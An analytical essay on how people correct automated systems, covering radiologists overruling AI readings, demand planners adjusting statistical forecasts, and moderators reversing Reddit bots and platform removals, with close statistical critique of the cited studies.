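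Sossavi and colleagues also tested whether the source of a reading mattered. Among equally wrong first readings, the odds of the second radiologist reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. This could reflect greater suspicion of AI, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. The researchers decided at random whether to tell radiologists who had done the first reading, and telling them raised the correction rate from 14% to 19%. The study was small, about 39% of the women had cancer, and one of its authors works for the AI's maker.

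### Cancers that nobody could see yet

A much larger study of breast screening shows that the same readers can track some errors well and others not at all. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women in England, with more than three years of follow-up. An AI replaced the second of the two usual readers. Pairs of human readers then settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed cases where the AI and the first reader had both recommended recalling the woman for more tests.

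The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. They overruled only 13 of its roughly 330 recalls of women whose cancer the original screening had found. But the AI had also recalled about 105 women whose cancer was found only later, between screenings or at the next one. The pairs overruled 80 of those recalls, or about 76%, which is close to the rate for false alarms.

Readers could have overruled the AI on these cancers without being careless. Some of the cancers may have been invisible at the time, and the AI often marked the wrong place, missing the right spot entirely in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location. Readers also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. These were available for 75% of the cancers they wrongly overruled, compared with about 50% of all the cases they settled. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed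 the AI's warnings because they saw no change since the last mammogram.

Overall, the pairs cancelled about 25 false alarms for every correct recall they overruled. That was beneficial if avoiding the worry and cost of about 25 unnecessary recalls matters more than one earlier diagnosis.

### Who decides that the clinician was right?

Studies of routine practice mostly look at disagreements, and their results depend heavily on which answer they treat as correct. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). The people writing the reports could see the AI's marks. Specialists reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them.

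The AI had flagged something on the X-rays of 503 people who turned out to have lung cancer, and the reports called 53 of those X-rays normal. Those 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the report had found something abnormal. But the AI had not always marked the cancer itself, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by the people who wrote the reports.

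Two studies differ on how often clinicians are right when they and an AI disagree. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), a chest radiologist reviewed 546 scans on which the AI and the original report differed and sided with the report in all but two. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), radiologists who could consult an AI disagreed with it about 144 possible fractures, and the AI was right in 76. The two AIs may have differed in quality, but the reviewer in the lung study may also have shared the blind spots of the radiologists who wrote the reports. The fracture results include no case in which both the AI and the radiologist were wrong, so any mistakes they shared probably went uncounted.

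### Why some radiologists gain and others lose

Individuals also respond differently to the same tool, which averages can obscure. In one experiment, 140 radiologists each read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. The effect of seeing the estimates ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale to increasing it by 1.3 points. Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

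Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Neither did skill without AI, when the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. Weaker radiologists had seemed to gain more at first, but a radiologist who happens to do badly on a few unaided cases will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI.

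The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered far more. When it was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their errors rose by 17 points, so as a group they were not reliably rejecting the worst advice.

Findings from other studies are mixed on whether experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers scored 82% and 46%, so they were better at rejecting wrong suggestions and still did well with correct ones. But in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), experts were more likely than non-experts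 to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI's diagnosis matched it.

In the ear study, professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements and senior trainees in 16%. The final diagnosis was right in 11 of the professors' 26 rejections and 14 of the trainees' 30. The professors were more likely to reject the AI, but there is no sign that they were better at judging when to reject it.

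## Do forecasters' adjustments make forecasts better?

Companies use software to predict demand for each product, usually by projecting past sales forward, and a demand planner can raise or lower the figure. The company then has a record of the system's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual sales. It can therefore check every week or month whether the planner's changes helped, whereas a hospital may never learn whether a clinician was right to dismiss a warning. An analyst can also grade the forecasts the planner left alone, because sales are recorded either way. However, if a forecast is so low that a shop runs out of stock, sales will understate what customers wanted.

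Forecast value added measures how much an adjustment reduces a forecast's error. Suppose the system forecasts 100 units, the planner raises this to 130 and the shop sells 110. The system was off by 10 units and the planner by 20, so the value added is −10. The planner was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. Any figure between 100 and 120 would have been more accurate than the system's forecast, so an adjustment in the right direction helps as long as it is less than twice the correction needed.

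### How much of an adjustment shows up in sales?

One adjustment can help or harm by luck. With many of them, an analyst can fit a line:

needed correction = intercept + slope × correction made + remainder

The slope and intercept come from regressing the needed correction (actual sales minus the system's forecast) on the correction planners made (their adjusted forecast minus the system's). If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the planners' corrections are right on average, so when they add 10 units, sales come in about 10 units above the system's forecast. A slope of 0 means that their corrections don't predict how far sales will differ from the system's forecast. With a slope of 0.4, sales relative to that forecast rise by only 4 units for every 10 the planners add. A slope above 1 means that they adjust too little.

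The intercept is the average correction needed when the planner makes none. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is −5, the adjusted forecasts are 5 units too high on average, however large the adjustment, as they would be if the planner had a habit of adding 5 units.

Adjustments with a positive slope can still make forecasts less accurate. If d is the needed correction and c the correction made, adjusting changes the squared error from d² to (d − c)², which is d² − 2dc + c². The average squared error falls only if the average of dc is more than half the average of c². If the regression of d on c has an intercept of 0, this requires a slope above 0.5.

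This slope differs from b in the equation for corrections, where b measures how much of the system's error the overseers remove. The invented team in that example had a b of 0.5. Its slope was also 0.5, so its corrections brought no net benefit. When the system improved, b stayed at 0.5 but the slope fell to about 0.15, because habit and noise made up a larger share of each correction.

One possible remedy is to multiply every correction by the slope. Halving the team's original corrections would lower the average squared error from 16 to 12. With the better system, keeping 15% of each correction would give an error of 3.7, compared with 4 for uncorrected outputs and 13 for full corrections.

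### Four companies that raised forecasts too far

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often did damage. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the errors as percentages of actual sales:

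| Forecasts that planners changed | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9%, 26.6% | 20.7%, 15.7% | 28% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1%, 39.6% | 20.2%, 17.6% | 34% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9%, 28.5% | 25.0%, 20.9% | 21% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1%, 64.9% | 21.2%, 43.2% | 51% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell but the mean error rose, so a minority of their increases must have gone badly wrong. Percentage errors exaggerate this somewhat, because a forecast of 300 units against sales of 100 is 200% too high, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low. Increases were also in the wrong direction more often than decreases were, and that measure doesn't have this flaw.

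The manufacturers' planners had some idea of which of the system's forecasts needed raising. The forecasts they raised had been too low by a median of 9.8%, and after adjustment they were too high by a median of 9.4%. As in the example of the 130 units, the planners tended to get the direction of the error right but adjust too far. They overshot less when they lowered forecasts, which went from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

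Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers gained an average of 3.6 percentage points from adjusting forecasts, and would have gained over 20 points if upward adjustments had been banned. The 20-point figure appears to cover only the lowered forecasts. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, as the 3.6 points are, the gain would be about 9 points.

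The researchers blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments, partly because planners pick up the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Among increases that followed an adjustment in the wrong direction, 43% also went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% of all increases. These repeated errors count against the simpler explanation of bad timing, such as a promotion lifting sales a month later than planned, because few adjustments should then be wrong again in the following period. Optimism would be a shared bias if most planners in a company had it.

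Small adjustments look more like a working habit. At the manufacturers, the smaller half of the increases went in the right direction 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 74% for the larger half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make some of these small adjustments to show they are doing their job. A consultant also told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and approve later ones with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but if it is right, a forecast's place on the agenda affects whether anyone corrects it.

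The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, though they called the result a forecast. A sensible safety margin looks like a habit of overcorrecting when it is compared with likely sales, which helps explain why the retailer's figures look so bad. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the planners for never defining what they were forecasting or working out how much the extra stock was worth.

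### What prompts an adjustment?

In a later analysis of more companies, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. This is a little better than it sounds, because changes unrelated to the needed corrections would have made forecasts worse for most products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, and large reductions were the most useful.

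The usual argument for letting people adjust forecasts is that they have private information, such as news of a promotion. The pooled data contain only weak evidence that planners used such information well. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or uninformative. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) identifies a large error in the previous forecast as one prompt for adjusting.

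A planner who reacts to the last forecast error can end up correcting for it twice. Suppose a customer places a one-off order and sales come in 40 units above the forecast. Many forecasting systems automatically raise the next forecast after such an error, perhaps by 12 units. A planner who adds another 20 because the system was "too low last month" is correcting an error that the system has already allowed for and that may never recur.

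### Predicting a manager's next adjustment

If adjustments come from habit, a person's earlier adjustments should predict their later ones. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009), Franses and Legerstee tested this at a pharmaceutical company whose Dutch headquarters sent statistical forecasts to about 50 managers in 35 countries. The managers' own forecasts differed from the system's about 90% of the time. A manager's earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight as the system's past errors in predicting the next adjustment.

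*What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2007) predicts each adjustment from those made one, two and six months earlier, along with past forecast errors. For forecasts one month ahead, the weights on the three earlier adjustments add up to 0.46 on average. If a manager added 100 units more than her usual amount in each of those months, the method predicts that she will add 46 more than usual this time. A manager who adds exactly 100 units every month has the most rigid habit, but she contributes nothing to the 0.46 because she never departs from her usual amount.

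The regression also explained 51% of the variation in adjustments, which is much weaker evidence than it seems. The company supplied 25 months of data, and the regression looks back six months, so each product has at most 19 observations. The regression uses at least nine predictors, and nine series of random numbers would explain about half of the variation in 19 observations. The average of 0.46 is more convincing, because chance alone would give an average close to zero or slightly below it.

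A manager can have good reason to keep making the same correction if the system keeps missing the same thing, such as a new competitor. But she would then be responding to the system's errors, and those had much less weight in managers' adjustments than the managers' own past adjustments did.

It is also possible that many managers were not adjusting anything. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, cite a survey in which 22 of 42 managers said that they did not use the system's forecast as an input. Two people who forecast separately by different methods will tend to differ in the same way month after month. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, describe the link with a simple equation:

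manager's forecast = α + β × system's forecast + intuition

A manager who starts from the system's forecast and changes it only for special events has an α of 0 and a β of 1, while one who ignores the system's forecast has a β of 0. The average β was about 0.4, so when the system's forecast rose by 10 units, the managers' forecasts typically rose by only about 4.

Legerstee and Franses (2007), in *Competence and confidence effects in experts' forecast adjustments*, found that the youngest and oldest managers adjusted forecasts more than middle-aged ones. Errors in the forecasts can't easily explain this difference, unless managers of different ages handled different kinds of products or markets.

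### Informative adjustments that still do harm

The pharmaceutical managers had useful information about future sales, but their forecasts were less accurate on average than the system's. Franses and Legerstee grouped the forecasts one month ahead into 171 combinations of country and product category. The managers' contributions helped to predict sales in 85 of these, pointed in the wrong direction in 12 and had no clear effect in the other 74. Adjustments can contain useful information and still make forecasts less accurate if the slope in the adjustment regression is above 0 but below 0.5. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011), shrinking the managers' adjustments made their forecasts more accurate.

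There is less evidence that habit itself caused the harm. Managers whose adjustments were easier to predict added less useful information to forecasts made one month ahead, but this was not the case for forecasts made six months ahead. The persistence of their adjustments had no clear link to accuracy at either horizon.

These results on large adjustments seem to conflict with those from the four companies, but the two studies compared different things. Fildes and colleagues compared individual adjustments and found that larger ones helped more. In their 2007 paper, Franses and Legerstee compared averages for each combination of country and product category. They found that the larger the managers' average adjustment, the worse their forecasts did relative to the system's, although a few extremely large adjustments seemed to help. Both findings could be true if planners make their largest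 changes when they have good information, while managers who make large changes month after month mostly do so without it.

Experts do better in some settings. Franses (2007) found that experts' adjustments made forecasts more accurate for almost all of the ten variables examined at the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, a government forecasting institute. A bureau with ten figures to forecast can presumably give each one far more thought than a planner with hundreds of products.

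### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to split the errors in probability forecasts. In its example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

- Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, and the difference is bias.
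- Someone who has seen the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, a measure of how closely the two move together, is also 0.0625, so all of the variation is information.
- A third person sees two tosses, without realising that one of them has nothing to do with the outcome. She says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625. The remaining 0.125 is noise.

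Information is the covariance between a forecaster's judgement and the outcome, and noise is the remaining variance in the judgement. For example, a planner adds information by raising a forecast because of a real promotion, but adds noise by reacting to a meaningless blip in last month's sales.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts of world events from four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams and picking out the best forecasters each improved accuracy, mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of the training, which was meant to reduce bias.

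The model estimates one level of bias for each group of forecasters, not for each person. If one forecaster is always more pessimistic than the rest, her pessimism counts as noise. Some of the noise these methods removed may therefore have been correction habits. The forecasters were also making their own predictions, not adjusting a machine's, so the result may not apply to demand planners.

If noise makes planners' adjustments less accurate, combining the adjustments of several planners should help. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues), simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

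### The same weight for every forecast

Even planners with good private information can use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to combine their own predictions with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

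A hypothetical example shows the problem with always averaging the algorithm's forecast and one's own. The algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of four products. The planner has no private information about the first two, and she guesses 60 and 140. Both actually sell 100, but she submits 80 and 120. For the other two, she knows about upcoming promotions. She correctly expects a rival's promotion to cut sales of one product to 60 and her own promotion to raise sales of the other to 140, but she again submits 80 and 120. All four forecasts are off by 20 units because she gives her own estimates too much weight for the first two products and too little for the others.

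The adjustment regression would not detect this. Her corrections are −20, 20, −20 and 20, and the needed corrections are 0, 0, −40 and 40. The slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, which looks like a perfect record. An analyst would have to fit separate lines, which would give a slope of 2 for products with private information and 0 for products without it.

Showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. They could then tell whether the algorithm had already used what they knew. In a further experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only when they had information it did not use, which reduced error by 34%.

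A company can also ask people only how far the algorithm's prediction should move to allow for what the algorithm doesn't know, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes. The paper proves that, when people's judgements contain random error, this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. A complete forecast also includes the person's errors about everything the algorithm has already taken into account.

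Another option is to let people adjust forecasts as they like and have a machine correct the result. Van Hove (2024) reports in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* that Brau and colleagues found forecasts became more accurate when software detected and removed the bias in planners' adjustments. This worked better than ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most of the real cases. The software can only remove the part of a habit that is stable enough to predict.

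It is less certain that planners will change their own habits. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making needless adjustments even when a display showed that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But *Do Experts' SKU Forecasts Improve after Feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2014) reports that after feedback and a training session at headquarters, the pharmaceutical managers stayed closer to the system's forecasts and their accuracy improved substantially. They had also learned how the statistical program worked, which people cannot learn from a display of past errors. The follow-up covered only three months, too short to show whether the change would last.

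### Forecasts from language models

Language models can forecast events for which a company has no sales history, but people may find it hard to improve on or learn from these forecasts. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. The errors were positively correlated, so people and models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have overlooked weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

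Byun and Wilder also work out when a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is can be sure of gaining from its forecast. In their main model, she can if

γ < δ × share of the variance in her own forecasts that is error

Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. If δ is 1 and half of the variance in her forecasts is error, γ has to be below 0.5 for her to gain from the AI. If only a tenth is error, γ has to be below 0.1, so a skilled forecaster needs an AI whose mistakes are almost unrelated to her own. If their errors go in opposite directions, γ is negative and she can gain from any AI that she knows is somewhat informative.

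In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement they identified was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing which cases to automate rather than from showing people the predictions.

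## Do moderators fix the machine's mistakes or apply their own limits?

Moderators decide which posts break a platform's rules, often after software has removed or flagged them. A demand planner eventually sees how many units a shop sold, but a moderator never gets a figure that shows whether a comment was too rude to stay up. When a moderator restores a comment that the software took down, we can usually check that decision only against another person's opinion. Frequent reversals could therefore come from moderators who catch the software's errors or from moderators who would allow more than the software does.

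### Reversals on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site whose communities, called subreddits, have their own rules and volunteer moderators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments in 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. Bots made 44% of these decisions. Disputed cases, in which at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same post or comment, account for 13.54% of all actions.

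In 87% of the disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human acted last. In 93.46% of those, a bot removed something and a human approved it immediately afterwards. Alipour and colleagues conclude that bots remove too much and that people correct this.

The order of events alone can't support that conclusion. The researchers treat the last action in a case as the correct one, so a human who acts last is right by definition. In their example, a bot removes a comment, one moderator restores it and a second moderator removes it again. They therefore count "remove" as correct, but would have counted "approve" if the second moderator had not reviewed the comment.

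Much of the pattern also comes from looking only at disputes. Bots can act as soon as a comment appears, and a person who agrees with a bot's removal creates no dispute. If moderators restored one in seven of the bots' removals at random, nearly every dispute would still begin with a bot's removal and end with a human's approval.

The paper does not give the more useful figure, the share of all bot removals that people reversed, but its totals set a rough limit. The bots took about 1.88 million actions, and at most 266,786 of these, or 14%, were part of a dispute. Moderators may never have looked at many of the rest. The share for removals alone would be higher if the bots also approved many comments. Alipour and colleagues describe the 266,786 as 46% of disputed cases, which fits with the 87% only if they were counting actions, since a typical dispute has one action by a bot and one by a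 person.

### Bad filters and routine approvals

Some reversals clearly fixed mistakes. A bot removed a comment by a self-described "europoor" because a filter for racist language caught the word, and a moderator restored the comment. In another case, a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched".

Moderators left obvious false matches uncorrected more often in some communities than in others. In politics subreddits, filters removed comments containing words like "idiot" even when the writers were talking about themselves, and moderators rarely objected. They may have missed these comments or been happy with a strict filter.

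Other reversals were not really corrections. One bot announced that it was "spam filtering all comments by default", so a human's approval was the second step in publishing a comment. Almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing the whole thread. If a bot takes down a thread and a moderator later reinstates it, the log can make it look as if they disagreed about every comment in it.

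Alipour and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the final decision from the text of a comment. It did better on disputes between bots and humans than on undisputed human decisions, and worst on disputes among humans. So moderators did not reverse the bots at random. But a moderator who restored every comment without a swear word would be just as predictable, so the result is stronger evidence that moderators were consistent than that they were right.

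Six other language models provide a more independent check, because they were given the subreddit's rules but had not learned from its moderators' decisions. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.5, they scored 0.56 to 0.60 on disputes with bots and 0.39 to 0.52 on disputes among humans. This weakly supports the idea that people were correcting real errors by the bots. However, the models were given each comment without its thread, and stronger models now exist.

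The logs stop in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and many of the bots were simple word filters. Newer systems make different mistakes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with the moderation service of Bluesky, a social network, on 1,000 random posts. The service found 12% of the posts that broke the rules and made no false alarms. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67%, but 45% of its flags were false alarms. A moderator checking that model's flags would have many real errors to correct, and they would be harder to spot than the error involving "entrenched".

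### When moderators overrule each other

Only 7.79% of the Reddit disputes began and ended with a human. Each dispute needs at least two actions, so there were at most about 22,500 such cases, or 0.6% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs. Moderators disagree far more often when researchers ask them about the same comments. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of large subreddits in which pairs of moderators disagreed about 13% and 23% of comments. Most disagreement between moderators is probably never logged, because hardly anyone reviews a colleague's decision.

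The audits also put the bots' record in perspective. A moderator who judged a colleague's decisions afresh might well overturn 14% of them too.

When one human moderator overruled another on Reddit, the one overruling had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But the margin of error was 14 days across 11,587 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 770 days. If the distribution of gaps was roughly bell-shaped, the more senior moderator did the overruling in only about 53% of pairs. Even that small excess could reflect rank, since a newcomer may hesitate to overrule a senior colleague who is wrong.

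### Three judges of the same comments

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes a case where people tightened the machine's limits, whereas on Reddit they mostly loosened them. The study used ten real comments from the news portal AOL, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. An AI system either published a comment and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it until a moderator approved it. The AI published seven of the ten, while the paid moderators approved five. The AI and the moderators disagreed about four comments, and in three of those the moderator blocked what the AI had published. Whether people loosen or tighten a machine's limits seems to depend partly on how strict the machine is to begin with.

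The company that runs the comment sections also asked 863 registered users about the same comments, who chose to leave them up 66% of the time. Users agreed with the AI in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%. Much of that gap exists because users and the AI were both lenient. If approval rates had been the same but the judgements unrelated, users would have agreed with the AI 56% of the time and with the professionals 50%.

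Barnoy concludes that the three groups apply different thresholds. That is probably true, but users and professionals must also have disagreed about which comments were worse. The professionals approved a sexually explicit comment that 55% of users wanted removed, and blocked a doxxing comment that 78% of users would have left up. If they were merely stricter than users, they would have blocked both. Users saw only the text, without the article or the thread, which may explain some of the disagreement. Each comment also had only one professional decision, so nobody can tell whether that decision reflected the platform's policy or one person's taste.

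### How strict are the people who label hate speech?

To measure one person's strictness, researchers need many people to judge overlapping sets of comments. For *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had more than 10,000 US online workers label 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The researchers then estimated each worker's severity with a Rasch model, the kind used to separate an examiner's strictness from an exam's difficulty. Unusually, a "severe" worker here is one who is reluctant to call something hateful.

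Labellers can disagree because they differ in knowledge, context and ideology. Earlier projects tried to make them agree by refining the definition of hate speech, but Kennedy and colleagues accept the disagreement and estimate how severely each labeller judges comments. Each labeller judged only about 20 comments, however, so the estimates can't show whether a labeller would be equally severe a year later.

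Kennedy and colleagues call these differences bias and remove them from the comments' scores. This puts every comment on one scale, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. A platform still has to decide where on that scale to start removing comments, and the average labeller's limit may not be the right one.

Rasch models normally give each person an "ability" score, but *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) uses the more neutral word "tendency" because it assumes no correct answer about what is hateful. It also gives each person a separate score for comments about each of eight social groups. Someone might be quick to see hate against one group and slow to see it against another. This is a form of pattern noise, which a single adjustment for severity would not remove.

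AI systems also have patterns of this sort, which can make a fair overseer look unfair. *Rating the Raters* found that all nine of its main models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. If a moderator checks one of these models and applies the average human standard to every group, she will reverse an unusually large share of its flags on comments about Muslims. Anyone who saw only her reversals might think that she tolerated attacks on Muslims, even though she was correcting the model's uneven standard.

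### What do successful appeals measure?

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) refers to the law's ban on deciding these complaints solely by automated means. A successful appeal against an automated removal should therefore involve a person correcting the machine.

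Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, puts the share at 39%, with 10% at YouTube and 46% at TikTok. Neither source separates automated removals from human ones. The closest available figure is the 7.47% "automation overturn rate" that PPC Land reports for Facebook and Instagram in 2024.

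The 7.47% and the 30% could both be correct, because they may have different denominators. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 250 of the removals and the platform reverses 75. That is 30% of the appeals but 7.5% of the removals. Neither percentage measures how many of the 750 unappealed removals were mistakes.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those whose content is removed. Many will think they have a good case, and some have money at stake. Shein, an online marketplace, reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided. Others may complain even without a good case. YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints in the same six months, so its low reversal rate could reflect weak appeals as well as accurate removals or reviewers' reluctance to overturn decisions.

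The Commission reports that independent bodies overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Only the most determined users get that far. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, one of these bodies rules for the user by default if the platform does not send it the content, and such a ruling is not evidence about the post.

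The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that independent experts warned Facebook in 2019 not to use reversal rates as its only public measure of accuracy, though they wanted it to publish them.

Drawing posts at random avoids the bias in who appeals. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, drawn evenly from nine categories, and judged that 84% broke the rules, so about one label in six was wrong by their standard. They also judged that 35% of the unlabelled posts most similar to these broke the rules, and appeals against removals would never reveal those errors. Humans assign three of the nine labels, so these figures don't measure automated moderation alone. The reference answers were also opinions, since two researchers judged each post and a third settled their disagreements.

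### Is a stable difference between moderators a mistake?

One moderator might remove twice as many comments as another, even after years on the same team. If the team bans rudeness towards other users, as the subreddit r/ChangeMyView does, both have to decide whether calling another user a Marxist breaks the rule. A moderator who considered such a comment in a study by Koshy and colleagues pointed out that some people would take it as an insult and others would not mind.

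The stricter moderator may have overlooked a guideline that allows political labels, a mistake she should correct once shown the guideline. Or both moderators may find the comment rude but disagree about whether it is bad enough to remove, which is a difference in values. Barnoy's users often judged a comment toxic but not bad enough to remove. They gave that reason 35% of the time when they left a comment up, and 38% of the time they said it was not toxic at all.

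The two moderators may also read the rule differently. Majumdar and colleagues saw something similar when two AI models disagreed about whether posts were rude or harmless. The model that called them rude tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the other tended to cite the exceptions. A log of removals looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a team would have to ask its moderators whether a comment breaks the rule and, as a separate question, whether it should come down.

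Where the guidelines leave the question open, there is a good case for treating disagreement as information. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, argues that if half of a comment's raters call it toxic, the split reflects different values, not a 50% chance of error. Forcing everyone to follow the majority would hide that split. Koshy and colleagues cite some researchers who worry that it would also entrench the views of dominant groups, and one of the eight moderators they interviewed thought that diverse perspectives on a team could be worth some loss of consistency.

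However, a user has good reason to object when one moderator removes a comment that another would have left up. She can't learn the rule from decisions that depend on who made them. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Koshy and colleagues that people of every political persuasion must feel they are "getting a fair shake or they don't participate". The objection holds even if each decision is defensible on its own, because the team is still treating similar users differently.

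Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to reduce this problem without having several people review every case. A model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote. It recommends a panel when it predicts that the team will split or that most colleagues will disagree with the moderator handling the case. In a simulation with comments that five people had rated for toxicity, sending about 30% of comments to panels of up to three people matched the majority view almost as often as sending them all. In a more realistic test, where online workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rudeness rule, about 60% of comments had to go to panels to get a similar result.

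Panels help most when one moderator is out of step with the rest. They do much less for close calls, as a short calculation shows:

| Moderators who would remove the comment | Chance that one moderator removes it | Chance that a panel of three removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A comment that 60% of the team would remove still has a 35% chance of going to a panel that keeps it. The simulations are consistent with this. Choosing comments for a second opinion by how much disagreement the model predicted did not seem to make decisions more consistent, because a second opinion on an evenly split comment is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority.

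For those comments, the team has to make the rule clearer. One moderator thought that seeing such splits would prompt colleagues to discuss a rule and perhaps agree on a compromise. The team could, for example, decide that political labels are not insults. A moderator who knows this and still removes a comment for the word "Marxist" would then be making a mistake by the team's own standard, even if she was not before.

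Contested comments are harder to find if an AI chooses which cases people see. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments and found that its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the ones people disagreed about most. A platform that sent moderators only the cases where this model's confidence was low would miss many disputes over values.

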